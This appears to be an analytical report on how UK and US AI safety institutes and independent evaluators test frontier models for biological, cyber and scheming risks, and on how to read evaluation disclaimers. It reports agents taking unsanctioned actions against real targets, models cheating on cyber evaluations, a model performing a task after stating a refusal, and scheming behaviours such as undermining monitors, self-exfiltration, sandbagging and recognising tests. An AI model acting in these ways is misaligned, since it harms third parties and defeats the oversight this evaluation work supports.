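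The government answered Birtwistle by saying that others in the department were dealing with bias. Kyle (2025) named two efforts in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. The first, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, backs new ways of tackling bias that combine social and technical methods. The second is the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

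Neither description includes testing advanced models. A programme could help a company build a fairer recruitment tool without examining the general-purpose model underneath it, or the next version of that model before its release. Assurance work could help an employer check a product before buying it, but the employer would probably have no access to an unreleased model and no power to change one. Kyle's reply shows that the department's work included bias, but he did not say who would test frontier models for it, as AISI does for cyberattacks, so Birtwistle's question about a plan remains unanswered for those models.

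The new policy was narrower than some of the criticism implied. In his letter, Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's work, arguing that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI also continued to study misinformation, Sunak's other example of a social harm. It published a study in September 2025 on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters and another in December on how conversational AI persuades people, both in the human influence domain.

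### What AISI published in 2026

AISI's publications give a rough check on its stated priorities. Its blog carried 41 posts for 2026 when it was copied on 17 November, the latest from 26 October. AISI's own labels do not match the six domains, and it has filed cyber and autonomous systems under one heading. Going by the title and summary of each post instead produces this count:

| Subject of the post | Posts |
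|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, including alignment and control | 10 |
| Cyber misuse | 8 |
| Dual-use science | 2 |
| Societal resilience | 2 |
| Human influence | 2 |
| Criminal misuse | 1 |
| Testing methods, tools and engineering | 7 |
| Safeguards in general | 1 |
| Partnerships, funding and other institutional news | 8 |

Autonomous systems and cyber misuse account for 18 of the 25 posts on particular domains. The border between them is uncertain because four of the posts under autonomous systems describe models that cheated, or acted without permission, in cyber tests or simulated attacks. Counting those four as cyber misuse would give it 12 posts and autonomous systems six, but the two would still account for most of the posts.

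The emphasis on autonomous systems is surprising given the 2025 press release, which gave weapons, hacking and crime as its examples and did not mention loss of control. Part of the explanation is that AISI was responding to events that an agenda written in May 2025 could not have planned for. During a routine cyber evaluation, it found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, and later an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target relies on. It also ran simulations to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar.

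The count is least reliable for dual-use science, because AISI withholds much of that work. Both posts appeared on 26 October and concern specialised biological AI tools. In one, AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models makes them safer. In the other, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological tools from limited information. Neither summary covers the question most readers would want answered, which is how much a general-purpose chatbot would help someone trying to make a weapon.

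AISI published only one post on criminal misuse in the period, setting out a way to measure how models assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. That count may understate the work of the team, which Kyle had announced prominently. AISI had explained its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material in December 2025, just outside the period, and much of the team's work may go straight to the Home Office. Posts also take very different amounts of effort, from perhaps a day for a partnership announcement to months for some human studies.

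So the count measures what AISI chose to publish and is poor evidence of how AISI divides its staff. It does suggest that outsiders will learn much more from AISI about cyber misuse and loss of control than about the other four domains.

AISI also extends its coverage by funding work by others. It can award more than £15 million in grants. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a fund to which AISI and several partners had committed £27 million. This funding again favours work on loss of control, although an earlier round of grants went to 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI.

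### CAISI's mandate

The United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, four months after Britain did, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre lost "AI" from its name in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The second renaming did not change the centre's stated testing duties. NIST describes them in the same words the Commerce Department had used for CAISI, except that "AI" has become "SI".

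CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI requires only that a risk have the potential to cause severe harm. An evaluator could therefore justify years of work on sandbagging under the British standard before any model had done it unprompted, while an official applying the American standard could reasonably ask for a demonstration first.

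"Demonstrable" is a sensible requirement for an organisation with little money because it discourages speculative projects, but it can delay work on a new danger until somebody has already seen it. Loss of control isn't among CAISI's examples, although the wording could cover it, and incidents in 2026 have made that risk much easier to demonstrate. The centre has moved a little towards working on it. NIST has announced the centre's practices for preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, and the centre has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

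CAISI's other duties concern competition between countries. It evaluates the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, tracks how widely people adopt foreign AI, and looks for backdoors (hidden ways to trigger harmful behaviour) and malign foreign influence. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
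- strategic competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Biological and chemical weapons aren't on that list, but they remain in the mandate, and CAISI has continued to work on them. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help with legitimate research or with something dangerous. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use. A benchmark like this lets a small centre use a company's experts to cover a domain, but it can't measure what a person could make with the answers.

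AISI publishes its own budget. The much smaller figure for CAISI comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and NIST's page on the centre gives neither its budget nor its staff numbers. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director.

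### CAISI's agreements and its unpublished work

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering pre-deployment evaluations and research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were continuing under updated terms. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

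Microsoft announced a partnership with AISI on the same day. The partnership covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on societal resilience. NIST does not list societal resilience among CAISI's tasks, so a company can work on different risks with each government.

The agreements let CAISI use classified settings, while its mandate refers to unclassified evaluations. The government as a whole may be testing for more risks than CAISI's own page suggests. CAISI leads a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Energy Department could contribute knowledge of nuclear weapons, which CAISI's mandate does not mention by name.

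Very little of this reaches the public. CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its findings on GLM-5.2 show how its mandate shapes what it asks. CAISI (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model released about six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Policymakers can see from these comparisons how far China is behind, but the comparisons are less useful for judging whether the model makes a particular attack more likely.

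CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and its agreements are with American companies, so much of its unpublished work probably concerns American models. Its publications alone could give the impression that it mostly tests Chinese ones. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports.

The government may now be choosing risks by criteria that are not in CAISI's published mandate. CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* that the administration has a framework for testing frontier models before release, and that CAISI plays a part in it. CNA also relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. In September, Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*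 that almost nobody knew what the framework contained. The campaign group Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages of records about it, but he thought they revealed very little.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed test for chemical weapons could itself be dangerous. But the government could say which domains its framework covers without publishing the tests, as AISI does when it lists dual-use science and withholds the details. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Birtwistle had a similar worry about Britain. Both governments had security institutes test advanced models, and neither institute has a clear duty to test for harms like discrimination.

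AISI is more open about its domains but has less control over which models it can test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

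### Where the two institutes overlap: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so that anyone could download and run the model. Before the weights were published, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model and concentrated on its cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

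The evaluators placed Kimi K3 in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a successful attack takes 32 steps. A skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours for an attack of that length, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access.

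The evaluators also tested whether models could write full exploits, which let an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so completing the attack on it doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-run company. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

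The institutes chose Kimi K3 for somewhat different reasons. The AI Security Institute had been selecting open-weight models that might lead their class in cyber capability, and had already said it would test this one. CAISI is supposed to assess Chinese systems and track competition with them, and it used the results in a long-running comparison of Chinese and American models. The same tests could serve both purposes, and the institutes avoided doing the work twice.

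The two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together but reported only on cyber risks, although biological and chemical misuse also fall within both their remits. The omission matters more for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and Moonshot can't recall the copies they have downloaded. The assessment was preliminary, and the model's weights were due to be published less than two weeks after its release, so the evaluators may have run out of time. Either institute may also have tested Kimi K3 for biological risks in private, but the public has no way of knowing.

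## Who tests for biological, cyber and deception risks, and what does each require?

AISI and CAISI could report on Kimi K3's cyber abilities before its weights came out because they already had the simulated network and the tasks. Most of an evaluator's work comes before the model arrives. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) estimates that running tests is often only a small part of the total effort and cost, perhaps 10%, and warns that a small team can need several months to build one good set. Its example is SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 programming problems for testing models. Many of the problems turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand. Apollo had an interest in making this point, since the same post asks funders to pay for building evaluations, but the SWE-bench case supports it. Because tests take so long to build,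 a team that has spent months on virology can't switch to network attacks when the next model appears.

The requirements for a credible test also differ by domain. An evaluator can stage an entire cyberattack inside a computer, but making a biological weapon takes manual laboratory work, and a chatbot's written answers only partly predict success at that work. A deception test may stop working once the model detects that it is being tested.

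### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much a specialist can do in a short time. From 2 to 9 April 2026 SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, without the filter that normally blocks biological content. It began with four sets of questions, which it gave to the later checkpoint:

| Question set | Subject | Score | Refused |
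|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing problems in practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on viruses of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model beat every human expert on all four sets, except one who answered only two questions on World Class Bio. The comparison is somewhat rough because experts often answered only some of the questions. Comparing models with each other is even harder. Anthropic's Opus 4 did better on the pathogen test but refused over 90% of the questions, and the few it answered don't show how it would have done on the rest.

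SecureBio also tested the model as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first, ABC-Bench, has three tasks: designing fragments of viral DNA, getting them past the checks that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot. The model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three, and better than the median expert, but did not set a record. The second, ABLE, has nine tasks from a protein design project that uses specialised biological software. The model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

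On ABLE's planning task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because it went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have scored the model's behaviour as perfect.

Three of SecureBio's scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, then spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. The models usually discussed concepts and withheld practical detail, although innocent-sounding requests sometimes made them less cautious. SecureBio thought this caution probably limited what a novice could gain, but that an experienced scientist might still get useful direction. The later checkpoint was capable of giving it. When asked to plan experiments for a set of samples, it proposed a series that largely matched a real study not yet published.

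SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model (get round its safeguards with specially designed prompts), so it could not say how far a determined user would get. It had access with the content filter off, so it also couldn't judge how well the released product would refuse dangerous requests, a limitation it acknowledged for its own refusal test of 542 prompts. The model's training to refuse was still in place, which prevented SecureBio from finding out everything the model knew. Two of its scientists had this problem in their own specialisms. A version without that training, which AISI asks developers for, would have helped SecureBio find out more of what the model knew.

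### Why high scores reveal little about the risk

It is hard to say what a score above every expert's means for the chance of an attack. Ho and Berg (2025) examined this question across eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they tested for biological risks. Among the other four, automatically graded closed questions were the most common method, making up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

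These question sets tend to saturate: models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. By June 2025 two of the three most common sets had largely saturated. Part of the reason is how the questions are written. In one section of LAB-Bench, a general biology set, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Another set, WMDP, often resembles a science quiz, and models pick up that sort of knowledge early because they learn from enormous amounts of published text.

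The third set was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg thought substantially more informative than the other two. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. Ten months later, GPT-5.5 scored 52%. Higher scores are still possible, but there are no human expert scores that high to compare them with.

Low scores are also easier to interpret than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help anyone do it, but a model that answers them well may not be much help to a beginner in the lab. Question sets are therefore less useful now that the leading models no longer score poorly on them.

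Other methods were often described too poorly to help. Ho and Berg noted that Anthropic had tested whether its model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and had set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement. The people without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would apparently require a score of 125%. The scoring may have allowed scores above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range. Some details of biological tests are dangerous to publish, but the scoring range does not seem to be one of them.

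Sceptics of the biological threat make two objections that none of these tests fully answers. Laboratory work depends partly on manual skills that people learn only by doing, and making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought they might be overstated. They noted that virologists don't seem to rank manual skills far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the evidence didn't show that models could enable amateurs to make a weapon, but that nobody could rule it out, and that Anthropic had been largely right to adopt stricter safeguards as a precaution.

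### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the first objection by putting beginners in a laboratory. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

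The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Laboratories commonly use this type of virus to carry genes, which made it a safer stand-in for a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

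Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless, and two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

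Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the estimate suggests that a very large effect was unlikely with these models and users.

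The models were weakest at DNA assembly. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to look at. More practised users might well have got more help from the same models.

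The study did not test the second objection. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project. On the other hand, a determined attacker could work for much longer than the study's eight weeks. Ho and Berg had expected both problems in any study of this kind. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

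A trial like this can't fit into a release schedule. The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, about seven times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, not counting the earlier recruitment, ethical approval and pilot tests. The study was published on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, according to the dates in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants could use it for only about the last two weeks.

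Ho and Berg suggested running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. That is more realistic, but a decision to release a particular model would still have to rely on faster tests and a judgement about how much had changed since the last study. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a method that falls between closed questions and laboratory studies, in which a model writes a protocol and AISI compares its performance with that of PhD-level experts. This tests planning better than closed questions do, but nobody has to carry out the protocol.

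The trial also needed unusual partners. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing. The funders had no authority over the trial's design. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, works at METR, whose own reports focus almost entirely on loss-of-control risks.

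### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests avoid most of these delays, since the target is software and a computer can often check whether the attack worked. AISI began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. The challenges have four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

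Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten runs in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

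AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reported that this checkpoint completed the network in six of ten runs. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten runs. No model had completed that range before. The earlier checkpoint had become stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. Ten runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that a test of one checkpoint can go out of date within weeks, without the developer announcing a new model.

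As in the Kimi K3 test, the ranges had no active defenders, so AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview covered only small, weakly defended systems. Models also face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI is now building ranges with defenders and monitoring. The estimate of human effort is also approximate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's earlier paper on the ranges, estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the company network, and AISI later raised this to 20.

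Irregular, the security company, does similar work with its own private tasks, which it sorts into easy, medium and hard. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models used to fail nearly all of the hard tasks and now solve roughly 60%. It describes an experiment that AISI and Irregular ran in parallel to find out whether evaluators were stopping their tests too soon.

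### How the computing budget changes the result

Evaluators usually limit how long a model may keep trying by capping its tokens or turns. This used to matter little, because most models soon got stuck and extra time only cost money. But when AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns, results kept improving, particularly for newer models. These models made use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators typically allowed, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget had passed 10 million tokens.

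Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* explained why a tight token limit distorts the result so much. Tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. No model AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

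The token budget has a large effect on AISI's headline measure, an estimate of the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is a stricter version of the time horizon that METR uses for software. For the best models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

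AISI kept the small budget in its long-running series so that it could compare new results with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to design them and find experts who can spend a day or more on each. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

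Larger token budgets improve models' scores more in some fields than in others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains in cybersecurity and difficult mathematics, but little gain on medical questions, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. Extra computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Evaluators of biological risk therefore can't assume that a few million more tokens would change a model's score on a set of questions, though they might change its score on agent tasks that use biological software.

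Computing costs are modest compared with those of a laboratory trial. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation at that limit as five runs on each of 107 tasks, which would come to a little over $5,000 per model at $10 a run. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, and a few of the hardest approached $100. Higher success rates quickly become expensive, since AISI has to double the budget each time to get about the same increase.

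Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, a success costs $50. The figure is high when the budget is too small for anything to work, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the model is just wasting tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. This helps evaluators choose a sensible budget limit. It also helps them judge the threat, because a criminal cares what a successful attack costs and can ignore the failures.

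The larger expense is staff and a secure setting. To see what models can do, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested them with access to the open internet and with the developers' cyber filters off, which it can do as a trusted partner. These conditions are realistic but risky, and they were in place during the incident in which agents acted against real targets. By October 2026, AISI had made security changes to its evaluations and said more work remained. Staff also have to examine what a model did, not only whether it succeeded, because models can cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

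### Why Apollo Research concentrates on scheming

Biological and cyber tests mostly measure how well a model can help a person who wants to cause harm. Apollo Research is more concerned with what a model might do by itself, and concentrates on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the model's developers did not intend. For example, a model might secretly weaken the software that monitors it, then deny having done so.

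Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before release and says it published the first evidence that leading models can scheme in context, meaning within a scenario that gives them a goal and an opportunity. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its research now focuses on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. If both happen, developers could end up with models that have only learned to hide what they are doing.

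Tests for deception also matter to evaluators of other risks. If a model recognised a test of dangerous biology and deliberately answered badly, the biologists would conclude that it was harmless, and their results might not reveal the mistake. A scheming model could undermine tests in every domain, so it makes sense for at least one organisation to specialise in detecting scheming.

Apollo Research's latest published evaluations vary in scope. In May 2026, it examined Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage, covert actions, attempts to undermine oversight, sandbagging, in-context scheming and self-exfiltration, in which a model tries to copy itself out of the developer's control. It also examined evaluation awareness, which is whether a model realises it is being tested. The July entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Apollo's *Scheming research* lists only strategic deception, in-context scheming and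 sabotage. Neither entry includes biological or cyber misuse.

Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. This suggests that Sol is not much worse than those models, but it doesn't show how safe they were. METR tested Sol's capabilities at about the same time, which complements Apollo's evaluation, though neither evaluator measured how Sol behaves in ordinary use inside OpenAI.

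### Tests that a model may recognise

Evaluation awareness, which METR had also encountered, is the hardest problem in this domain. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's system card, Apollo could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. Apollo had received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, shortly before the model's release in February. More time might have helped Apollo build less obvious scenarios, but it would not have guaranteed a result.

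According to the news site Forkast, Sol's output mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The drop has at least two possible explanations. Sol may have inferred that it was being tested less often, or it may have inferred this just as often but written it down less. An evaluator who reads only the model's output can't easily tell which explanation is right.

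The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. None of them sabotaged the research, although two Anthropic models often refused certain safety tasks. The simulated surroundings were realistic enough that models could not reliably distinguish them from real use, but the tasks were still recognizable as tests. When asked, models could reliably tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary work. They may not do this unprompted, but their ability to do it makes the absence of sabotage less reassuring.

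Souly and colleagues had access to the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) for the Anthropic models, but not for GPT-5. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when the evaluator can see the reasoning behind it, so GPT-5's record in this test is weaker evidence than the same record from an Anthropic model.

In a paper summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*, some AISI researchers criticised the field of scheming research, arguing that some studies rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lack clear hypotheses and control conditions, and define scheming loosely. These are fair criticisms of work that presents one alarming transcript as a finding. Apollo's comparison of Sol with earlier models at least provides a baseline. But the problem of realism is hard to avoid, because a model can recognise a scenario that gives it an obvious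 chance to misbehave as a test.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, told the US Senate in September 2026 that methods for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and called for action before models learn to hide deception. The next day Apollo argued for embedded evaluators, who would have deep and lasting access to a developer. It thinks they need this access to check the claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. METR had reached a similar view about alignment, which makes the proposal more persuasive than if it came from Apollo alone.

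Apollo, which became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose), also sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for misbehaviour. Customers who worry about scheming are more likely to want it. This commercial interest doesn't make Apollo's findings wrong, and its result for Sol was hardly alarming, but it is a good reason to want other groups, such as AISI, to test for scheming too.

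### The requirements compared

With more money, evaluators can run more cyber tests, but they can't shorten eight weeks of laboratory work or stop a model from recognising a test. The table compares what testing requires in each domain. Its entries on secrecy for cyber and scheming are partly inferences from how models learn, since a model may train on any published test.

| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Scheming |
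|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Virologists and molecular biologists; for a trial, also laboratory staff and statisticians | Security specialists who can build vulnerable networks and judge how long an attack should take | Researchers who can write realistic scenarios and interpret a model's reasoning |
| Time | About a week for SecureBio's tests; eight weeks in the laboratory and months of other work for a trial | Less than two weeks for Kimi K3, with tasks built beforehand | Months to build a good set of tests; Apollo now wants lasting access |
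| Cost | Low for question sets; for the trial, a laboratory and more than 20,000 hours of participants' paid time | About $10 a run at AISI's 50-million-token limit, plus the cost of building ranges and keeping them secure | Mostly the time of the staff who build scenarios and read transcripts |
| Secrecy | High, because questions and answers could help an attacker | High for tasks and newly found weaknesses | High for scenarios, because a model could learn to recognise them |
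| Access | A model without filters or training to refuse, as well as the released version | Filters off, a large token budget and sometimes the open internet | The full chain of thought, several checkpoints and evidence of how the developer uses the model |

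## What does a coverage disclaimer tell the reader?

An evaluator that has no virologist, or only a week with the model, can still publish useful results if readers know what it had to leave out. Evaluators usually explain this in a few sentences near the front of a report or in a footnote. Those sentences describe different limits, so a reader should adjust for each one differently rather than treat them all as one general warning to be careful.

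### What disclaimers limit

Some disclaimers tell the reader what the evaluator left out. The simplest list risk domains it did not test. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed persuasion among the risks it had not assessed, so its results don't show whether the model could persuade people. An evaluator may also leave out propensity, or how likely a model is to try to cause harm. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities but not its alignment. Its results may put an upper limit on the damage Sol could cause, but they don't show how likely Sol is to try. Or an evaluator may leave the safeguards largely untested. SecureBio found GPT-5.5's refusals relatively robust in conversation but did not systematically try to break them, so its finding applies best to people who ask a dangerous question and give up when the model refuses.

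Disclaimers can also concern the quality of the evidence. METR accepted several of OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without checking them, so its conclusion depends partly on those statements being accurate. Other disclaimers warn that a measurement is too uncertain to rely on. METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and it considered none of them robust, so quoting the 11.3 hours without that warning would be misleading.

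The remaining kinds of disclaimer concern the evaluator's position relative to the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, so readers should not assume the developers had any duty to act on its findings.

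METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains most of these disclaimers, carefully worded.

### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, clause by clause

METR concluded that, if trends held, further development of OpenAI's models would pose low risk through AI R&D automation or rogue replication over the next six months. The conclusion does not cover the period after the spring of 2026, when the six months ended, or a model that resulted from an algorithmic breakthrough, which METR said it could not rule out.

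METR then named what it had left out:

| Not assessed | A reader may conclude that | A reader may not conclude that |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | METR's finding of low risk rests mainly on what the model can't do | The model would behave well if it were more capable |
| Misuse | The finding is about AI agents acting by themselves | The model gives criminals little help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Evidence on these weapons has to come from somebody else | The model knows too little to help make one |
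| Persuasive abilities | METR did not base its finding on how well the model influences people | The model could not talk a supervisor into giving it more access |
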